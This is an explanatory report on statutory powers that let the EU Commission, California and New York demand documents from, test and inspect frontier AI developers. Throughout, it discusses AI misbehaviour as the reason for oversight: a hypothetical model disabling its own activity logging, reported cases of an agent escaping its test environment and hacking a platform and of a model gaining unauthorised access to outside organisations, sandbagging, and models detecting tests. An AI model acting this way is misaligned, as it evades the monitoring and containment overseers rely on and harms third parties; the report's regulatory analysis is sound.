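# Statutory information-gathering and inspection powers over frontier AI developers

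## The kinds of information power and the laws that grant them

Information-gathering powers give a public authority the legal means to find out what a company is doing when the company might not otherwise tell it. Regulators of banks, medicines and nuclear plants have long had them. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to write such powers for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

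Three statutes matter most. The *EU AI Act* (2024) governs the EU market, and the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it in July 2026. California's governor signed *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced its text in March 2026.

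California's legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety documents voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It therefore made reporting mandatory. Both state laws address "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The EU's term, "systemic risk", is wider and covers serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 51 of the AI Act applies the term to the most capable models.

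### Five ways of finding out

A state can require a developer to publish information or to file it with an authority, usually in confidence. It can also demand particular documents or answers, test the model, or send officials into the company's offices. In practice, these powers differ in who chooses which information is disclosed.

In a hypothetical case, a developer's safety staff run 200 trials on a new model. In four of them, the model switches off the software that records its actions, and the staff describe this in an internal memo.

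Under a duty to publish, the company decides how much of the memo the public sees. California requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new model. The company writes the summary, so it might cover the four trials in a paragraph or in half a sentence, though the law forbids materially false or misleading statements. The developer may also redact the published text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

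A duty to file mainly changes who reads a developer's account, since the developer still writes it. California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), for instance, receives regular summaries of the risks from a developer's own use of its models. The state's public-records law does not apply to these summaries, so a developer can be more candid in them than in a public document. The office still receives only a summary, not the underlying document.

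A power to demand documents lets the authority choose which ones it sees. For example, the European Commission can use Article 91 of the AI Act to require a company to hand over an internal memo about a model interfering with its own monitoring, and it can fine the company for withholding the memo or giving an incomplete answer. But the request must specify what information the Commission wants, and the Commission may not think to ask if nobody outside the company suspects the interference.

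Article 92 lets the Commission seek access to a model through an API (a software connection for sending the model queries) or by other technical means, and run its own trials. The Commission can then test the model even if the developer wrote no memo or never ran the trials. But the results only show how the model behaves now, not who in the company knew about the four failures in March or what they did about them.

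Officials who enter a developer's premises have access to the widest range of evidence, because they can find a memo they did not know existed. The Digital Omnibus lets staff of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, examine and copy records during an inspection and ask employees for explanations on the spot. This power covers certain AI systems, which are products or tools that run on a model and which EU law treats separately from the model itself.

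The EU has some version of all five powers, since the AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data and to report serious incidents. The two American statutes rely on developers to publish and file information, and neither gives the state power to test a model or enter an office.

### From training to internal use to release

A developer trains a frontier model by using computers to adjust the model's numerical parameters, called weights, over a very large body of data. Lawyers and engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Once the model works well enough, the developer's own staff begin to use it. The developer may release it to customers or the public weeks or months later, or not at all.

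Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define the middle stage, internal deployment, as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. They distinguish this from development, when the system is not yet operational. A system in internal deployment, also called internal use, does real work, such as writing the company's software, analysing experiments or helping to design the next model.

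The stages overlap. A developer can keep training a model that its staff already use, and internal use can continue after release. Both state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but they exclude third parties who receive it mainly to develop or evaluate it. A developer can therefore give outside testers a model without deploying it under either law.

Internal versions also differ from public ones. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which lack the training that makes a public chatbot refuse dangerous requests. Staff may also give an internal model permissions that no customer's copy would have, such as access to the company's private code or the ability to launch training runs. So even when a public version exists, people who test it may learn little about the internal one.

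Once a model is on sale, outsiders can learn about it from user complaints, academic testing, press coverage and competitors' analysis. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use produces no such information, and that outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose. They contrast this with American nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins.

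Two disclosures in 2026 support most of this, and in both the developer chose what to disclose and when. In August, Anthropic's risk report disclosed an internal model that was stronger than Claude Mythos 5 and closed to the public, as Gizchina reported in *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026). In September, *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, calling the company's Astra model "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". Productivity had risen so much that OpenAI brought some of its plans forward by six months.

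"No signals" slightly overstates the problem, because employees talk. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources to report on models that the two companies had not released. An authority can learn from such leaks that there is something to ask about, but they are a poor substitute for test results, and regulators cannot count on getting them.

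### Who the laws cover, and from when

| Law | Authority | Companies covered | Thresholds | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, acting through the AI Office | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 training operations; no revenue test | Model duties since 2 August 2025; Commission powers over model providers since 2 August 2026 |
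| California SB 53 | OES receives filings; the attorney general sues | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones | More than 10^26 training operations; "large" means annual revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS) receives filings and makes rules; the attorney general sues | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The same as California | 1 January 2027 |

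The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the 10^26 used in two American state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A developer whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would face the EU's heavier duties if it sold that model in Europe, but would have no duties under either state law. The state threshold is a fixed cutoff, and the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. In the EU, a model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can argue that it exceptionally does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other criteria.

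EU law also defines a broader class of general-purpose AI models below the systemic-risk tier, which can perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many products. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives an indicative threshold for this class of 10^23 operations, which applies to models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. Providers of models below the systemic-risk tier have documentation duties but not the extra duties on risk assessment and security.

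The $500 million test is based on gross revenue in the preceding calendar year and includes the revenue of the developer's affiliates, so a small laboratory inside a large group can qualify as a large developer. An independent start-up with a huge model and $40 million in revenue would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to publish a basic report on each release and report critical safety incidents, including a loss of control that causes death or injury. It would not have to file summaries about internal use or write a safety framework, the document in which a large developer sets out how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk.

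The text of California's SB 53 contains no start date, but the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives it as 1 January 2026. New York's original act would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law, but the amending act changed this to 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the amendment also introduced the compute and revenue thresholds, to match California's.

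In the EU, the duties of model providers began a year before the Commission could enforce them. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini confirm in the WSGR Data Advisor that the Commission's powers over these providers took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned, even though the Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems. Under the one remaining transitional rule, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring into compliance any model they put on the market before 2 August 2025.

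None of the thresholds is permanent. The Commission can change the EU threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

### Release, use, training or the company itself

For a model that a company keeps internal, what triggers the power matters more than the size of the fine or the breadth of a document request. The trigger might be releasing a model, using it, training it, or simply being a certain kind of company.

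Release is the traditional trigger for disclosure duties. Kwon and Casper trace it to product regulation, which assumes that a company develops a product before selling it and that the danger comes from how customers use it. The transparency reports in California and New York follow this pattern, since a developer must publish one before or when it deploys a new model. Release is easy to observe and date, but a duty tied to it doesn't cover a model that never leaves the company.

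A duty triggered by use addresses the risk more directly. Both states require large developers to file summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. But it can be hard to tell when use has begun. Both statutes require a safety framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally", and neither defines "extensively", as Kwon and Casper point out. Internal models can also change from week to week without a new version number, so there may be no obvious moment for a fresh assessment.

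The earliest notification duty is tied to training. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the EU's systemic-risk condition, or of it becoming known that the model will. Developers have to reserve computing capacity long in advance, so they can usually foresee that a model will reach the threshold. The duty can therefore arise at the planning stage, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. However, it falls on a "provider", which the AI Act defines partly as the party that places the model on the market.

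Some duties apply to the company itself. In California, a developer becomes a frontier developer when it begins a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. A large frontier developer must maintain a safety framework and review it every year, even if it releases nothing that year. These duties cover unreleased models without anyone having to prove how staff use them, but the authority has to know which companies qualify, and California keeps no register. New York will have one. From 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and the DFS office will publish a list of developers that have filed. The RAISE Act requires the statement to give the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not a list of the models the company is running.

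## How the European Commission demands documents from model developers

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from any provider of a general-purpose AI model, whether or not the model poses systemic risk. The Commission exercises this power through the AI Office, and Article 101 sets the fines for refusals and for careless or misleading answers.

### From dialogue to deadline

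Under Article 91, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before sending a request. This can help the office find out which records the company keeps.

The request must specify the information required, state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Act sets no minimum deadline. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which lays down the procedure, only requires the Commission to weigh the facts, the law and the interests of everyone concerned when setting one, including the need to move quickly. A provider that wants more time must ask before the deadline passes and give reasons. The Commission then considers whether an extension would harm its investigation.

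The provider or its representative must answer the Commission's request. If the provider is a company, the people with legal authority to act for it must answer, though they can have their lawyers reply. The company remains fully responsible if the lawyers' reply is wrong or incomplete.

Tips can help the Commission decide what to ask for. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other companies' models. In the earlier example, an employee who knew about the memo on the four failed trials could tell the office about it, and the office could then ask for it directly.

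### Existing documents and new answers

The Commission can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require a provider to draw up. It can also demand "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the provider is complying with the Act.

Article 53 applies to general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds duties for those with systemic risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering. Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can use to show compliance, adds a safety framework for each company and a Model Report for each model.

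| Document | Who draws it up | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI, section 1) | All providers, except those of open-source models without systemic risk | Intended tasks, release date, architecture and number of parameters; training methods and design choices; origin and selection of the data; computing power and energy used |
| Additional documentation (Annex XI, section 2) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Evaluation methods and results; adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave; fine-tuning; how the software components fit together |
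| Copyright policy and training-data summary | All providers | How the provider complies with EU copyright law; a public summary of the training content |
| Safety and Security Framework | Signatories of the Code's safety chapter | How the company identifies systemic risks, decides whether they are acceptable and chooses safeguards; who is responsible for each task |
| Model Report | Signatories of the Code's safety chapter | The model's capabilities and behaviour; the risk assessment and safeguards; why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable; reports from outside evaluators |

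The Commission can use the framework to identify whom to ask about. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the framework must show how the company has allocated four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. For example, if the framework names a team as the owner of loss-of-control risk, the Commission can ask what that team knew at a particular time.

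Signatories send their frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office without being asked. The Code requires a Model Report to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the office can interpret the results for itself. But five samples can miss a rare failure. If a model switched off its monitoring in four of 200 trials, five trials drawn at random would include at least one of those four about 10% of the time. The Code also requires the company to include any trial that materially informs its understanding of a risk, but the company decides which trials meet that standard.

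Under its power to demand additional information, the Commission could ask for more than these standard documents, such as the records of all 200 trials, the staff's memo, or a written explanation that the company has not yet produced. The implementing regulation also provides for a company to share information in real time through an API, with the Commission setting the method and duration. The main limit is that the information must be necessary. A memo about a model disabling its own monitoring clearly bears on the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, but a presentation about subscription prices probably does not.

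Nearly all of this material comes from the provider. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, call this a weakness. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to check claims about computing power and evaluation results. The Commission can do part of this checking through its power to test models.

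### The scientific panel's route to a request

The Act also gives outside experts a way to start a request. In June 2026, the Commission announced that it had appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*). Most work in academia, and they serve renewable 24-month terms (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

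To get information from a provider, the panel must send the Commission a substantiated request, because it cannot demand anything from a company directly. The Commission may then write to the provider if the panel needs the information for its tasks and the demand is proportionate. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the panel acts through a rapporteur, a member who handles the matter, with the authorisation of at least a third of the members, which is 20 on a panel of 60.

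The panel can also vote by simple majority to issue an alert about a systemic risk. An alert can lead the Commission to request information, evaluate the model, or classify it as posing systemic risk. The lower threshold for information requests makes sense, since experts may need documents before they can tell whether an alert is justified.

### One ceiling for breaches and refusals

Article 101 of the Act lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently breached its duties under the Act, ignored a request for documents, gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, refused access for an evaluation, or disregarded an order to reduce a risk.

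*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum fine of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for ignoring an information request or denying access. Article 101 contains no such tier. The figures match those in Article 99 for misleading answers to national authorities and to the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems.

If the maximum fine for withholding a document were lower than the fine for the breach it revealed, a company would have a reason to withhold it. Suppose a provider with a turnover of €100 billion has a memo that would prove a serious breach. If the maximum fine for withholding it were 1% of turnover, the provider would risk up to €1 billion by withholding the memo and up to €3 billion by handing it over. Under the actual text, it risks up to €3 billion either way, and withholding the memo is a further offence.

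Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025. If the Commission counts the whole group's turnover, the maximum fine on Google in 2026 is about $12 billion. The €15 million alternative sets the maximum only for providers with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with €40 million in annual revenue could be fined more than a third of that amount.

These are maximums, and the Commission must keep the fine proportionate. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider has made, including under the Code. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which EU competition authorities use to charge companies for each day of delay. But it sets no rate for them and does not list them among the penalties the Commission may impose, so it is unclear whether a company that stalls could be charged daily.

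### From preliminary findings to the Court of Justice

The Commission can use all its powers over model providers, including its power to gather information, before it opens formal proceedings. The implementing regulation that allows this entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures before proceedings begin, such as keeping a model off the market, if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage.

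Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply can run to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence. The original request for documents can have a shorter deadline.

After receiving the preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the Commission's file. It gets every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets redacted. A small group of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can usually see the unredacted file on the provider's behalf, but they may not share its contents with the provider. This arrangement matters most when evidence comes from a competitor or from a customer that has built a product on the model.

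If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case. It can reopen the case if it based that decision on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, within five years of its end. The five years start again each time the Commission requests information or access to a model, invites the provider to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings. The total cannot exceed ten years unless a court case suspends the period. For example, if a provider sent a misleading answer on 1 March 2027, the Commission would normally have until 1 March 2032 to fine it. Further requests could extend that to 1 March 2037 at the latest. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and this period can also restart.

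A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount, so it can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Dialogue first, with a reward for signing the Code

For the first year of the model rules, the AI Office relied on cooperation. It has held technical compliance dialogues with providers since August 2025, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls them "a first tool of choice". Officials use these dialogues to discuss how a company assesses and reduces risk, and to suggest improvements. The Commission planned to intensify them after August 2026 and to use its formal powers where they were not enough.

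Voluntary conversations with developers are practical for the AI Office because it is small. In June 2026, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A technical conversation can settle a question that would otherwise take several rounds of formal letters. But the company can choose how much to disclose, and officials may not notice what it leaves out.

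In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories of the Code "increased trust", as Christoph explains, while companies that do not sign can expect more requests and must supply more detail. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed. As of May 2026, Meta was the most prominent developer that had not.

The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, as Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out. The law firm finds it unclear what increased trust in signatories will mean in practice. It also notes that the Code goes further than the Act in many areas, so signatories may take on extra work for an unclear benefit.

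### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55.

Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gave more details from an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner. The Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they act on outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but said the Commission had left out some providers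 it was already in close contact with.

The Commission also used its formal power to write to more than 30 companies about copyright, because they had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

The word "simple" may matter legally, because in EU competition law a company can decline to answer a simple request without being fined, though it can't give a misleading answer. The Commission must issue a binding decision before it can penalize a company for not answering. Euractiv describes a similar sequence for the AI Act, in which the Commission sends a second request before a company faces a fine for not replying. Article 101 of the Act already allows a fine for failing to comply with a request and doesn't require a second one. The Commission therefore appears to be giving companies an extra chance to reply.

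### OpenAI and Anthropic

The most serious use of the power so far concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the providers to get their models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he also mentioned the power to withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

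By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews. The AI Office asked, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. Both companies had signed the Code, but they still faced formal demands once something had gone wrong.

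Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating the companies. That is accurate in the ordinary sense of "investigating", but the Commission can investigate without opening the formal proceedings that might lead to a fine. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models that a developer is still testing.

In November, the Commission followed up by asking the companies about all instances in which their models had breached containment, whether these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The scientific panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The request for *all* instances obliges the companies to disclose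 any breaches that outsiders have not heard about. Leaving one out, even through negligence, could lead to a fine.

On 6 December 2026, the Commission was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open as early as that month. The Commission had not publicly announced any formal proceedings or fines against a model provider.

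## How the European Commission tests a model

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office test a model itself, because the provider's documents may not show whether the model complies with the Act or how dangerous it is. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 sets out the procedure. A provider that refuses access faces the same maximum fine as one that withholds documents.

### Grounds for an evaluation

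The AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Article 92 also lets the office evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate the risk to the EU as a whole, even if it has not asked for documents first. In both cases it must consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, but does not need its consent.

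How soon the Commission can start testing depends on its legal ground for doing so. For example, to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for compliance after the summer's incidents, it would first have to conclude that the companies' answers were insufficient. It could test the models to investigate a systemic risk, such as loss of control, without first reaching that conclusion.

Article 92 specifically mentions a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel as a reason to investigate a systemic risk, though the European Commission can also investigate without one. Under Article 90, the panel may issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It may also do so if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but the Commission has not classified it that way.

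*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets out the panel's procedure. Members can begin preparing an alert on their own initiative, and if three of them ask, the chair can arrange a hearing to gather evidence. The alert needs a majority vote and must describe the facts and the panel's reasons.

The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model, seek corrective measures or close the alert. If it asks the panel for more evidence, the two weeks start when the evidence arrives. The office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for a provider's documents, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert. The panel can therefore make the office consider a risk by a deadline, but it cannot force an evaluation.

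### The access decision

Before asking for access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and procedures. In the example of the model that switched off its activity records in four of 200 trials, officials might learn that the safety staff had run those trials in a special test environment, and could then ask to use it.

The Commission makes the request in a formal decision, which must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. Under the Commission's 2026 regulation, the decision must also specify the technical means, tools and components the provider must make available. The decision can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, and the provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation.

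The number of trials the Commission can run matters because dangerous behaviour can be rare. Testers need 149 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 2% of the time, and about 30,000 if it occurs once in 10,000 trials. A provider that limited the Commission to 100 trials a day would make the larger test take 300 days without refusing any request.

The Commission can also require the provider to disable logging of the testers' activity, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A provider that could read the test questions in the logs could train its model to pass the test or learn what the Commission suspects.

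### From an API to an employee's access

Article 92 mentions APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The implementing regulation spells out what those means can be.

| Access | What it lets testers do |
|---|---|
| API | Send the model queries and read its answers |
| Internal access | Not defined; presumably, use the model through the company's own tools |
| Source code | Read the programs that train or run the model, or that filter its answers |
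| Weights | Run the model independently, train it further and study its internal calculations |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check which version of the model answers a query and what other software affects the answer |
| System state | Inspect or change what is happening inside the system while the model is working |
| Employee-level access | Do whatever the provider's own staff can do |

The list is not exhaustive, and access can go beyond even employee level, but it must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. To measure how often a chatbot helps with requests for weapons instructions, testers probably need only API access. They would have a much stronger case for requesting the weights if they suspected that the model was hiding its capabilities.

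That suspicion is hard to test from outside. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's response to the Commission's consultation, gives the example of OpenAI's o3 model. METR, an independent evaluator, tested o3 before its release in April 2025 and warned that the test setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. METR also had limited access to the information it needed to interpret the results. If o3 failed a task, METR could not tell whether the model was unable to do it or had held back.

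Uuk concludes that nobody could have detected deliberate underperformance without seeing the model's internal reasoning. Reading that reasoning would help but would not be conclusive, because a model might not write down everything that influences its answer. Testers with access to the weights can try other methods, such as training the model briefly on the task and checking whether its score rises by more than so little training could explain.

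Testing through an API can also leave testers unsure what a good result means. Suppose the Commission's testers run 200 trials on the model from the earlier example, through the public API, and see no failures. If the failure rate were still 2%, this would happen only about 2% of the time, so something has probably changed. The company may have fixed the model, or added a filter to the public product but not to the version its engineers use. The model may also have detected the test and behaved differently. Access to the hosting infrastructure would reveal a filter, and access to the company's internal tools would let the testers repeat the original trials under the original conditions. It is harder to establish whether the model detected the test, even with access to its internal state.

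### Who does the testing

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It normally issues a public call and can keep a standing list of those who qualify. It can also hire experts through the EU's procurement rules or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. If a panel member's work as an evaluator could compromise a task they are already doing for the panel, the Commission must give that task to someone else.

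When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider. It must also consider the expert's previous evaluations for the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the preceding 12 months. These are factors to weigh, so a contract with a model developer nine months ago does not automatically disqualify an expert. Experts must declare their interests and stay independent for the whole appointment.

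The experts must also keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission has to check their security arrangements before appointing them. An expert may receive a model's weights, which competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to steal. The Commission may dismiss an expert whose security lapses or whose independence comes into serious doubt. The provider can submit reasoned objections to an expert, but these are grounds for dismissal only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria.

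The Act separately expects providers of models with systemic risk to involve outside evaluators in their own risk assessments. The AI Office plans to score those evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The AI Office discussed the plan with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The Commission could naturally look for its own testers in the same organisations, but it has to weigh ties such as recent work for a provider.

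### What the consultation changed

The Commission published a draft of the implementing regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, broadly supported the testing powers and wanted to extend them. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet companies, wanted to narrow them. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes much of the draft, so readers can compare the draft's wording with the final text.

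| Issue | Draft | Uuk's request | CCIA Europe's request | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access beyond an API | Includes weights, infrastructure and employee-level access | Keep it; add versions without safeguards | Use an API first and other access only as a last resort | Kept, but access must be appropriate to the objectives |
| Logging | Commission can have it disabled and removed | Keep | Delete | Commission can have it disabled |
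| Interim measures | Available before proceedings open | Allow them later too; confirm that they cover models already on the market | Delete, or add a right to be heard | Kept, with neither change |
| Experts' interests | No declaration | Public declarations covering three years; a one-year ban on joining a provider afterwards | Exclude members of the scientific panel | Declaration required; no ban; panel members still eligible |
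| Provider's objections to an expert | No formal route | None | A formal right to object | Provider can submit reasoned observations |
| Reply to preliminary findings | At least 14 days | None | At least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | None | Only on significant new evidence | By formal decision; "at any time" removed |

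The Commission kept all the testing powers that industry had attacked. CCIA Europe called the access list "unlimited" and objected most strongly to employee-level access, which it said went far beyond comparable EU laws. It also argued that Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model for compliance only after documents have proved insufficient. That is a fair reading of the rule on compliance evaluations, but Article 92 also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, and these have no such condition.

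CCIA Europe's objection to the logging power is more practical. Companies use access logs to detect intruders, and Article 55 of the Act requires them to protect models with systemic risk from cyberattack. The association suggested a controlled environment in which logging continued but confidentiality rules protected the test. The final regulation could allow this, because the Commission can have logging disabled only to the extent necessary. For instance, if testers held a copy of the weights on government computers, the provider could leave its own logs running.

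Industry did better on procedure, getting half of the extra time it wanted for replying to preliminary findings, a way to raise concerns about experts, and slightly tighter wording on reopened cases. The Commission did not grant its request for waivers of the 50-page limit on replies. It also still allows one expert to evaluate several competitors, which CCIA Europe feared could leak trade secrets, although previous appointments now count in judging an expert's independence.

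The draft already contained most of what the Future of Life Institute wanted, and the final text strengthened the rules on experts. But the Commission did not adopt several of the institute's other requests, including a right for researchers and civil society groups to submit evidence and a duty to publish summaries of evaluation results. Without that duty, the public may never learn what an evaluation found. The regulation also does not explicitly protect complainants' identities, which Uuk had sought for companies that build products on a provider's model and fear losing access to it.

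The final text does not mention versions of a model without safeguards either. Uuk argued that testing only the released version could mask dangerous abilities, because a refusal does not show what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards. If a provider's staff can use versions without safeguards, the Commission could try to obtain them as part of employee-level access. The provider might reply that such a version is a different model from the one under evaluation.

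### Orders, commitments and interim measures

The Commission can ask a provider under Article 93 of the EU AI Act to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and non-EU providers' duty to appoint an EU representative. It can also ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are binding in practice because a provider that ignores one can be fined.

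The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A leaked memo or an unsatisfactory answer is not enough by itself. Article 93 does not attach this condition to a withdrawal or recall, even though taking a model off the market is more drastic. The Commission would still struggle to defend a recall in court without strong evidence, and test results are the most obvious kind.

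A provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The company in the example might promise to run its monitoring software on separate machines that the model cannot reach. The Commission can make the promise legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. If the company breaks a binding commitment, the Commission can reopen the proceedings. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the rules. He warns that vague commitments would show providers that the AI Office is reluctant to confront them.

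Because tests and negotiations take time, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases where there is a threat to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. For example, it can keep a model off the market while officials examine it.

CCIA Europe argues that the Commission's power to order interim measures against models is unlawful. It says that the AI Act and the EU's general rules on product supervision provide for such measures against AI systems but not against models, and that an implementing regulation cannot add to the powers in the law it implements. It also objects that providers have no right to be heard before an interim order. The first argument has some force, because the Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that authorise detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and neither Article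 92 nor Article 93 mentions interim measures. But Article 93 already allows the Commission to keep a model off the market, so the Commission could argue that an interim order is an early and temporary use of the same power. A provider that received an order could ask the EU courts to decide.

The Commission's power to order a model's withdrawal also has practical limits. Many companies may have built products on the model by the time the Commission acts, and withdrawing it would disrupt all of them. If the developer has published the weights, it can stop distributing them but cannot retrieve the copies that others already have.

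### The office's capacity

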